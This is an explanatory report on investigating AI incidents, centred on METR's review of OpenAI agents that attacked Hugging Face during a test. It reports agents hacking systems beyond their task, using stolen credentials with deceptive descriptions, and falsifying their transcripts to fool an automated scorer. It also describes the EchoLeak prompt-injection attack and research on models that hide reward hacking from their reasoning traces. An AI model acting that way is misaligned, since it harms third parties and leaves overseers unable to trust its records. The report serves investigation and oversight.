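OpenAI wrote its own report, using findings from METR and Redwood, and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. The METR investigation is the closest thing to an independent review of the case, and its terms are unusually well documented.

METR and OpenAI agreed on the terms of the review on 29 July, nine days after OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on the review with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. The Indian Express reports that they could study the agents' logs only on site. They could ask for datasets but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

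METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by METR's estimate. It needed the models because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days.

OpenAI set the dates. The period ran from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator access to the package service, to 13 July, the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. In practice nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed to answer seven questions:

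1. Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them internally or only testing them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal their actions?
6. Did copies of the models collaborate, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last of these questions. It was useful to add because so many of the tasks that agents discussed were ones no OpenAI model had solved. It also directs attention away from the models and toward the test, which an outside group had designed. An investigator would want to ask it anyway, but should also ask who chose to run the test in that environment.

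The scope of METR's review excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise went, how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned remedies would be effective. It also excluded agents' further compromises of OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check its claims.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR had secured in advance the right to describe the scope and terms of the work, and it states at the start of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used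 the research model. It commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response.

The limits on scope probably kept more from readers than the redactions did. Readers can see where a paraphrase replaces a quotation, and METR says the cuts did not change the findings. But nobody outside OpenAI can say what the investigators would have concluded about the training runs or the remedies, which they never examined.

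### What METR thinks an investigation should establish

METR had published its own list of questions on 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies systematically log incidents of this kind and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading those investigations or at least reviewing them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

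An investigation would first establish what the misbehaviour was. Reviewers would find out which models took part, under what conditions and with which safeguards switched on. They would follow the agents' reasoning through the incident and check for deception and for collusion between copies of a model. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

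The second half of the proposal is a root cause analysis suited to a trained system. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, and to find out whether it emerged suddenly. They would then judge whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address those causes.

This takes a good deal of access. METR wants outside researchers to be able to:

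- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments to reconstruct events
- interview staff
- search training data with automated classifiers, for instance to count how often similar incidents occurred during training

For the most thorough investigations, METR adds ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data and measure how the model's behaviour changes. This is the nearest equivalent to the counterfactual test in root cause analysis. Developers can in principle retrain a model without a given factor, whereas air crash analysts have to imagine the flight without it. Retraining a large model may be too expensive, however.

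Six of the seven questions in the August investigation correspond to questions in the proposal. The investigation left out the proposal's questions about whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern, whether agents would have gone further, how training had produced the behaviour and what could be done about it. Access also fell short of the proposal, since the investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. METR had acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was of the narrower kind, and no full one has followed it.

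### The case for an independent investigator

Critics objected to the scope soon after the report appeared. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure mattered more for judging how severe the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, is Redwood's chief scientist, so Shlegeris was criticising the scope of an investigation that his colleague had helped carry out.

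Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the secrecy. She pointed out that assessors get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates aviation accidents in the United States. Since 1975 it has been independent of the Department of Transportation, whose rules and inspectors may have contributed to a crash. The board decides the scope of an investigation and can subpoena evidence. It relies on airlines, manufacturers and unions, which join investigations as parties and provide specialists to help gather the facts, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause. The board publishes much of the factual record, though the law protects trade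 secrets. It can recommend changes but cannot order them.

Federal law also keeps the board's conclusions out of civil suits for damages. A company that investigates itself has no such protection, so any admission in its report could be used in court if someone sues. A careful company lawyer would want the report to include less about who knew what, which is often the information a safety investigator most needs.

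An agency modelled on the NTSB would have difficulties with speed and staffing. The board commonly takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, by which time an AI company may have retired the model and rebuilt the environment. METR and OpenAI both published within six weeks of the discovery. The agency would also need people who can read millions of words of agent reasoning, and most of them work for the companies or for a few small research groups. These difficulties are reasons to have preliminary reports and a well-paid staff, but they are weak arguments against giving the investigator a right to the evidence.

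METR gave practical reasons for accepting these limits. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it wants to reduce the disincentives to voluntarily sharing information about incidents. They were aware that they might discourage developers from inviting outside researchers in after the next serious incident. They write that this concern influenced judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their substantive conclusions.

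The reasoning is sound for an investigator who needs an invitation. If METR had refused the terms, the public would probably have had only OpenAI's account, without the evidence that agents were trying mainly to understand the scorer. The same reasoning is also the critics' best argument, because the NTSB does not have to consider whether an airline will invite it back. OpenAI replied in a statement to The Indian Express that the collaboration set an important precedent and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations.

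*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a risk report rather than an incident and relied only on that report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. On 15 October Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement, under which six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic keeps a limited right to redact material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture.

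Reviewers with good access may still be unable to publish much of what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A similar table would be worth including in an incident review because it shows readers how much they are taking on trust.

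Outside researchers have also examined one matter that the August terms excluded. One METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring for misbehaving agents, and they found a number of new vulnerabilities. METR published a report on this work in October. As of 23 November 2026, METR's list of publications, *Updates*, included no METR report on Anthropic's own incidents.

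### What the law requires, and by when

Incident-reporting laws mostly require companies to notify an authority quickly. Only the European rules call for something close to a review. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the final Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out the details for companies that sign it. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

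| | EU Code of Practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report due | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
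| Contents | Dates, harm, chain of events, the model's involvement, the response, a root cause analysis | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement, whether it involved internal use of the model | Date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | None required | None required |
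| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities |

The root cause analysis under the Code has to describe the model outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. Signatories should also report related patterns from their monitoring, such as data on near misses. California and New York have no comparable requirement, and a developer there could meet its duty with a single page.

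California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Two of its four kinds require death or bodily injury, caused either by theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or by loss of control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

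Only the fourth could fit the July case. OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But wherever Wijk and colleagues saw agents give a reason, the reason was to fool the automated scorer, not people at OpenAI. Lawyers could argue about whether fooling the scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

If the incident qualified and the reporting period began on 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, a report to California would have been due by 4 August. Under the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, a first report to the AI Office would have been due by 25 July, assuming the duty covers a research model used only in testing. OpenAI announced the incident in a blog post on 21 July, before both dates, but a public post doesn't satisfy a duty to report to an authority.

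Reports under the Code go to regulators, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. California exempts its reports from public records requests and is due to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027. A regulator could therefore know a great deal about an incident without other developers learning anything from it.

Some events fall outside all of these rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with posts. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it until Reuters reported it in September. The company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. The Next Web found that the episode did not fit cleanly into any of the European categories either. It caused no measurable harm, but it had much in common with the July attack, and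 an outside reviewer would have wanted to know about it.

### OpenAI's voluntary deadlines

OpenAI responded on 16 September with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and reports on six earlier cases. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, in both testing and use. A case need not have caused harm or belong to a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. That makes the framework broader than any of the laws and means near misses can qualify.

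Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. The third track, for complex cases that generally involve third parties, has no fixed timetable (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). Published reports are to cover what happened, any harm and how OpenAI discovered the behaviour, among other things (ITPro, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*).

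OpenAI told reporters that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). So the deadlines apply to the simpler cases, and the most serious incident OpenAI has disclosed would have had none. There are good reasons for some delay. A victim may need time to close a vulnerability before it becomes public, and OpenAI lists security, legal and responsible-disclosure obligations as grounds for withholding details. OpenAI may also issue an initial notice before an investigation ends, roughly as it did in July. An outer limit for the final report, like the European one, would have been a small burden on the company.

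OpenAI also decides which cases qualify. Employees who think a case should be public and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, but the framework gives no outside body a say. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the six reports are a first set and not a full account of known cases. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties made them public. Researchers cannot use the reports to estimate how often such behaviour occurs, and OpenAI warns against doing so.

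The earliest of the six cases dates from October 2025, so about eleven months passed before the public heard of it. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have also reported incidents months after the fact. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, wants Congress to require such reporting. He told The Indian Express that he believed the July attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies still choose which incidents to report.

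## Evidence from logs, reasoning traces and reruns

Investigators learn a great deal from interviews when the operator is a person, but when it is a model they depend mostly on records that someone decided in advance to keep. Ezell and colleagues divide these records into activity logs, system documentation and information about tools, and match each item to the kinds of cause it can reveal.

| Group | Item | Question it helps answer |
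|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | System prompt, user prompts, web pages and other material the agent read | What had people told the agent, and what else was in front of it? |
| Activity logs | Inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffold | Did the software around the model drop or alter something? |
| Activity logs | Reasoning traces, responses and actions | What did the agent do, and how did it seem to interpret the task? |
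| Activity logs | Timestamps and identifiers | In what order did things happen, and which copy of the model acted? |
| System documentation | Change logs for the model and scaffold | Did a recent update introduce the problem? |
| System documentation | Training data, feedback and methods | Could training have encouraged the behaviour? |
| System documentation | Exact version, settings and access to the model | Can investigators repeat the run? |
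| Tool information | Permissions, version and instructions for use | What could the agent do, and what did it have to go on? |
| Tool information | The tool's state before, during and after, with any errors | Did the tool fail or mislead the agent? |

Activity logs can omit the cause of an incident. In the invented refund case, reviewers would find the changed meaning of "returned" only in the history of the order-lookup tool. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example of a browser-using agent whose log may consist of screen snapshots. These may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

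Records also have to be kept until somebody asks for them. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending it when an investigation begins, and keeping them longer where agents handle money or have access to people's accounts. The July case suggests that 30 days is too short. OpenAI's timeline starts 90 days before the alert that exposed the activity, so a 30-day limit would have erased the first two months of records by the time of the alert.

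### EchoLeak and the limits of public information

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs showed that an email with hidden instructions could lead Copilot to disclose private information without the user doing anything. This is an example of prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads takes over its behaviour. Microsoft fixed the problem after the researchers reported it.

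Public advisories describe what happened in the Copilot incident, but Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain why. Copilot's scaffold evidently failed to filter the incoming email and to block the private information from leaving, but its design is not public. It is also unclear what range of emails would have had the same effect. The model may have failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or it may have distinguished them and complied anyway.

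The two explanations call for different repairs. If the model could not tell the commands apart, the developer could mark outside text more clearly. If it could tell them apart, clearer marking might achieve little, and the developer would need to change the model's training or limit what it can send. To determine which explanation is right, investigators would need the email, the prompts the scaffold built from it, the model's reasoning trace and its outputs. They would also need the change log for Copilot's defences to judge whether the repair addressed the cause or only this email.

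### How far to trust a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace can help explain why a model acted as it did. Ezell and colleagues mention an OpenAI agent that wrote in its trace that it would cheat on a test by skipping part of the checks. They also warn that a trace does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the answer.

In a 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often reasoning traces mention what influenced an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer, such as a remark from the user or a note in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the trace mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. They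 also trained a model in settings where it could earn reward by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2%.

Given these results, a reviewer cannot rule out a factor just because the trace omits it. This is less worrying for long agent tasks. Although a model can use a hint on a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, it can hardly plan an intrusion over several days that way. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor when a task was hard enough to require written reasoning.

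In the July traces, agents wrote openly about faking their records to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues searched all the transcripts for agents manipulating their own reasoning traces and found no evidence of it. This may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the traces. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which developers penalised a model for thinking about reward hacking, and the model learned to hide the behaviour. A reviewer should therefore ask the developer whether training ever rewarded or punished the contents of the trace, because if it did, a trace that shows no misconduct is much weaker evidence that none occurred.

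### Asking the model afterwards

A pilot can tell an investigator things the flight recorder does not capture, such as that she had slept badly or had mistaken one warning light for another. A model questioned in a new session cannot do this, because it has no memory of the incident. If the investigator supplies the transcript, the model reads about the event as any other analyst would.

Continuing the original session is somewhat better because the model still has the earlier text in its input, but it may still have no access to the process that produced its answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described carrying the one, the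 method taught in schools, which was not the method it had used.

Models may have some ability to report on themselves. In a later experiment, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model's processing and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The result is scientifically interesting, but the success rate is too low for an investigator to rely on such reports.

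People also invent reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it, but their accounts, unlike a model's, usually include facts about the day of the incident that investigators can check elsewhere. A model's account is best treated as a list of hypotheses. Reviewers can ask the model the same question many times in different words and discard explanations that change with the wording, but an explanation may stay the same only because it is the most plausible one to write.

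### The records of the July attack

In a large incident, investigators also have to find out how much of the record they have. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 80 transcripts and later about 285. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. During the second visit, the investigators sampled messages from the agents' board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Most of those transcripts were missing. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

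OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts under a simpler rule that selected any agent in the evaluation that had used the main board. This brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. The board held about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, and estimated that the entries they could not classify included a few thousand more. The published figure of more than 70,000 depends on that reconstruction.

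To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for each one's origin. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the probable author of six more, and failed on one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, though the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of it because some were cut short or were missing stretches lost when a machine reset. One failure in 100 is statistically compatible with almost 5% of messages having authors outside the set, so the sample alone supports only "about 95% or more". The sample also covered only the main board, and agents sometimes exchanged information elsewhere.

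The transcripts had no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock, then hid some known times and checked the estimates against them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. Such errors can make an effect appear to come before its cause. Three agents seem to have falsified records before the agent that spread a technique for doing so did, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that faulty timestamps had created that impression.

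At least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained falsified entries, in which the record of a command or its output differed from what had happened. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, because their automated search missed some falsifications that they found by other means, and a thorough falsification might have left no trace in the transcript. In this incident, the reasoning traces were therefore more trustworthy in one respect than the record of actions, contrary to what most investigators would assume. The practical remedy is to keep a second record of actions where the agent cannot reach it and compare the two.

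The investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model used by about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

More subtly, the analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and attached an innocent-looking description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent, asked by the investigators to review the episode, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the concern because the agent had obtained approval from others on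 the message board. That approval deserved little weight, since those agents were involved in the same misconduct.

Wijk and colleagues warn that the anecdotes in their report may be too charitable to the agents or exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. The researchers did not catch any analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed a lie.

Some of their findings are more prone to this problem than others. People can check the origin of a message against the original text, but a judgement about motive depends on how the analyst read a long transcript. Results also depend on how a behaviour is defined. A strict search found that at least 20% of agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. A reviewer who quotes either figure should also state the criterion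 used.

### Finding the step where a run went wrong

Researchers are also building tools for the narrower task of failure attribution, which means finding the step that caused a particular run to fail. These tools usually look for the decisive step, which *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

*A Survey on AgentOps* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that applies the counterfactual test from root cause analysis to single steps. Let σ be the run, and let f(σ) be 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Let g(σ, i) be the same run with step i corrected. Step i is at fault if f(σ) = 0 and f(g(σ, i)) = 1.

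Wang and colleagues call the definition "quite limited", partly because an agent's work depends heavily on the prompt it receives before the first step. In the refund case, stopping the payment would have prevented each loss, so a tool could correctly identify the payment as the decisive step 300 times without flagging the outdated tool description. Some failures have no faulty step. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) excluded 12 of the 100 failed runs collected for it because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. *CatchBench* (2026) points out that a run may also contain poor steps other than the one marked decisive.

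*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automatically identifying which agent and step caused a failure. It contains failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent but only 14.2% for identifying the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the step is harder to identify because one agent may act many times in a run, so a tool can pick the right agent but the wrong step.

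Results have improved since. Deng and colleagues tested eight methods with three models from 2026 on all 184 runs in Who&When. Exact-step accuracy ranged from 14.7% to 52.7%, and their own method, DeFA, scored highest. The three methods that Zhang and colleagues had used reached at most 37.5% with the newer models, so the gain seems to come from both better models and better methods.

DeFA first maps which steps used information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one run, agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. A web-browsing agent retrieved a table at step 12, another agent compared the rankings at step 16, and step 19 gave the answer as five instead of six. The table had included the missing film, *Demon Slayer*, but the second agent had overlooked it, so DeFA identified step 16 as the error. Checking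 only the final answer would not have revealed whether the search or the comparison had failed.

The highest scores come from a larger successor, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), its builders injected one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Tools score far higher on these than on failures that arose naturally.

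| Test | Failures | Exact step found | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 natural | 52.7% | Deng and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 218 natural | 27.1% | Duan and colleagues |
| AFTraj, natural part | 55 natural | 54.5% | Xu and Gao |
| Who&When Pro, text sample | 300 injected | 80.3% | Deng and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro, all text runs | 6,257 injected | 90.9% | Duan and colleagues |

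*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both the 90.9% and the 27.1% for the same method, trained separately on each benchmark. Run length explains some of the difference. Who&When Pro runs average about six candidate steps and TraceElephant runs about 27, so a guess is more likely to be right on Who&When Pro.

Injected errors may also be recognisable for the wrong reasons. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. A simple word-based classifier that read each step's reasoning separately found 95% to 100% of the faulty steps. In one of the systems, the reasoning almost always stopped after the injected error, so choosing the last step with reasoning would usually find it.

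Xu and Gao then trained models on that system's labels. The trained models were at least 99.7% accurate, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most nine points. On the 55 natural failures in another benchmark, AFTraj, the general-purpose models GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each found 54.5% of the decisive turns, while a word-based classifier found 20%.

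The results on natural failures are the better guide to a real incident, and they suggest that a tool will name the wrong step about half the time or more. It can still save work by giving a reviewer a place to start reading. On Who&When, the best tools came within three steps of the right answer in about 70% of runs. The July transcripts were far longer than anything in these benchmarks, so the same accuracy may not hold for them.

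### Reruns and the rule of three

A rerun repeats the model's task under recorded or deliberately changed conditions. Investigators can run the same model many times under nearly the same conditions, with no memory of earlier attempts, to test a suspected cause, including one suggested by a trace, an interview or an attribution tool. After an aviation accident, they can put another crew in a simulator, but they cannot repeat the event with the original pilot in this way.

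Suppose the retailer's reviewers take one of the 40 conversations in which the customer mentioned still having the parcel. They restore the original model version, system prompt, tool description and order record, and run the agent 200 times. It wrongly pays the refund in 12 runs, or 6%. They then replace the outdated sentence about the meaning of "returned" with a neutral one of similar length, change nothing else, and run the agent another 200 times. It pays the refund in none of these runs.

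When 200 independent runs produce no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero, with a 95% upper bound of 1.5%. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

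The true rate with the old sentence could also plausibly lie anywhere from about 3% to 10%, but the two ranges do not overlap. If removing the sentence had made no difference and the rate were still 6%, 200 reruns without a failure would happen about four times in a million. The reviewers can conclude that the sentence made wrong payments more likely in this conversation. They have measured a disposition, which is a model's tendency to behave in a certain way, stated as a rate under given conditions.

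The reviewers cannot conclude that the repair is complete. At the upper bound of 1.5%, the agent would make 150 wrong payments in 10,000 similar conversations, and lowering that bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without a failure. The sentence alone was not enough to cause the failure, because the agent handled the case correctly in 188 of the 200 runs that included it. The experiment also does not explain why training produced a model that sometimes trusts a tool description over a customer's plain statement. It covers only one conversation, so the reviewers should repeat it with the other 39.

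Reviewers should also compare the failure rate in the reruns with the rate that weekend. At the rerun rate of 6%, the agent would have had to handle about 670 conversations of this kind to make 40 wrong payments. If the logs contained only 50, the agent failed in 80% of them, and the reruns would not be reproducing some important part of the original conditions.

According to Ezell and colleagues, restoring those conditions requires the exact model version, the complete inputs, the runtime environment and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. Websites may have changed since the incident, and a company may have retired the model. Reviewers can then use a newer model or a simulated website, but they are testing how a similar system tends to behave. If the failure recurs, the suspected cause becomes more plausible, but reviewers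 learn little if it doesn't, because a condition they couldn't restore may have been necessary for the original failure.

The July attack would be especially hard to repeat. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model that OpenAI has since shut off. The company says it encrypted the model, so a later inquiry could in principle decrypt it and run it again. Investigators could then show fresh agents a saved copy of the message board and count how many join in. That would measure how newcomers react to the board, but not how likely the board was to appear and grow. To estimate that, investigators would have to repeat the whole evaluation many times in a sealed environment, because the 1,200 agents influenced one another throughout and so count as only one run.

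## Which human-factors categories apply to a model

Investigators developed their categories of human error by studying people, who get tired, remember yesterday's shift and worry about losing their licences. A model does none of these things and, unlike a pilot, can repeat a task 200 times from the same starting point. Investigators can still use some of the categories for models, but they need a different kind of evidence for others and must drop a few.

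### How a model differs from a human operator

A retailer's 20 clerks have different habits, but if it gives every conversation to one model, every copy has the same habits. If one copy misreads a status field, most of the others probably will too, as they did over the invented refund weekend. The error rate per opportunity is therefore more useful than the number of errors. Copies can still behave differently, because chance affects their choice of words and each one reads different text. For example, roughly 500 of the agents on OpenAI's message board in July never joined the attack.

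A clerk who learns of a mistake on Saturday can avoid repeating it on Sunday, but the refund agent began each of its 300 conversations with no memory of the others. Some agents do have long-term memory, which Wang and colleagues describe as a store outside the model that the software searches for relevant entries. Reviewers should check what that store contained, since one wrong entry can carry an error from session to session.

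Developers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it, and the change reaches every copy, but it can also have side effects. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which edits to a model noticeably worsened its results on several benchmarks, and they warn that rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests can make it refuse too much. An error rate that reviewers measured before retraining may no longer hold, even for behaviour the developer did not mean to change.

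A model has no career or body at stake, so reviewers can't assume that fear made it cautious or silent. Investigators can reasonably consider fear in people, because a pilot shares the danger with her passengers and a nurse can lose her licence. A model may have learned from human writing to act as though it had something to lose, but reviewers would have to show this from its behaviour.

*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) points out another difference: a small change in a model's input can produce a large change in its output. A reviewer who finds that an agent follows a rule in one wording therefore still has to try other wordings, whereas a valve that holds at one pressure can be expected to hold at a slightly lower one.

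### Three tests for a category

These differences make it risky to carry a category over just because the name seems to fit. Reviewers can put three questions to each one:

1. Can evidence identify it?
2. Does it help predict whether the failure will happen again?
3. Does it point to a corrective action?

"Carelessness" fails all three for the refund agent. Nothing in the logs distinguishes a careless refund from any other wrong refund. Reviewers can't use the label to predict which conversations will go wrong next, and the only remedy they can draw from it is a line in the system prompt asking the agent to take care. "Outdated information in the input" does much better. Reviewers can find the old tool description in the logs. In reruns of one conversation, the agent paid wrongly 12 times out of 200 with the old description and never without it. The company can correct the description in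 a few minutes.

Whether a category applies may depend on who is investigating. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, proposed a way to classify the public reports in the AI Incident Database. They acknowledge that outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. Outsiders nearly always know what it was for and often know what technology it used, but experts have to infer the technical cause. Ezell and colleagues describe a case in which this method yielded "distributional bias" as the cause of a chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities. Someone with the training records could have checked for a more specific cause that the developer could fix, such as instructions to human raters that produced biased feedback.

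The Department of Defense guidance on HFACS covers evidence and corrective action. Investigators must support each code with a statement and consider which codes help to fix the problem. The guidance has no equivalent check for prediction.

### The HFACS categories, one by one

Researchers have adapted HFACS many times for human operators. Lv, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) Applications in Transportation Human Factors*, reviewed 15 years of work and found versions for aircraft maintenance, air traffic management, railway dispatching, polar shipping and the transport of hazardous goods by road. In their review, AI is mainly a tool for investigators, used for instance to extract causes from accident reports. Plioutsias and Sarkar (2026), in *Automating HFACS-Based Mishap Analysis Using AI-Assisted Text Classification*, also use AI as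 a tool for applying HFACS to accidents, not as the subject of the analysis.

No published version of HFACS seems to treat a model as the operator. Bellay and colleagues come closest, but they adapt a different list, the "dirty dozen" causes of human error that trainers use in aircraft maintenance. The verdicts below are therefore a synthesis, made by applying the three tests to each category, and nobody has tried them on a collection of real incidents. For mental states, the table follows the finer divisions of the Department of Defense edition.

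| Category | Verdict | Reason or new test |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based errors | Applies with a new test | Compare the plan in the reasoning trace with the action; for a forgotten step, rerun with the instruction repeated just before it |
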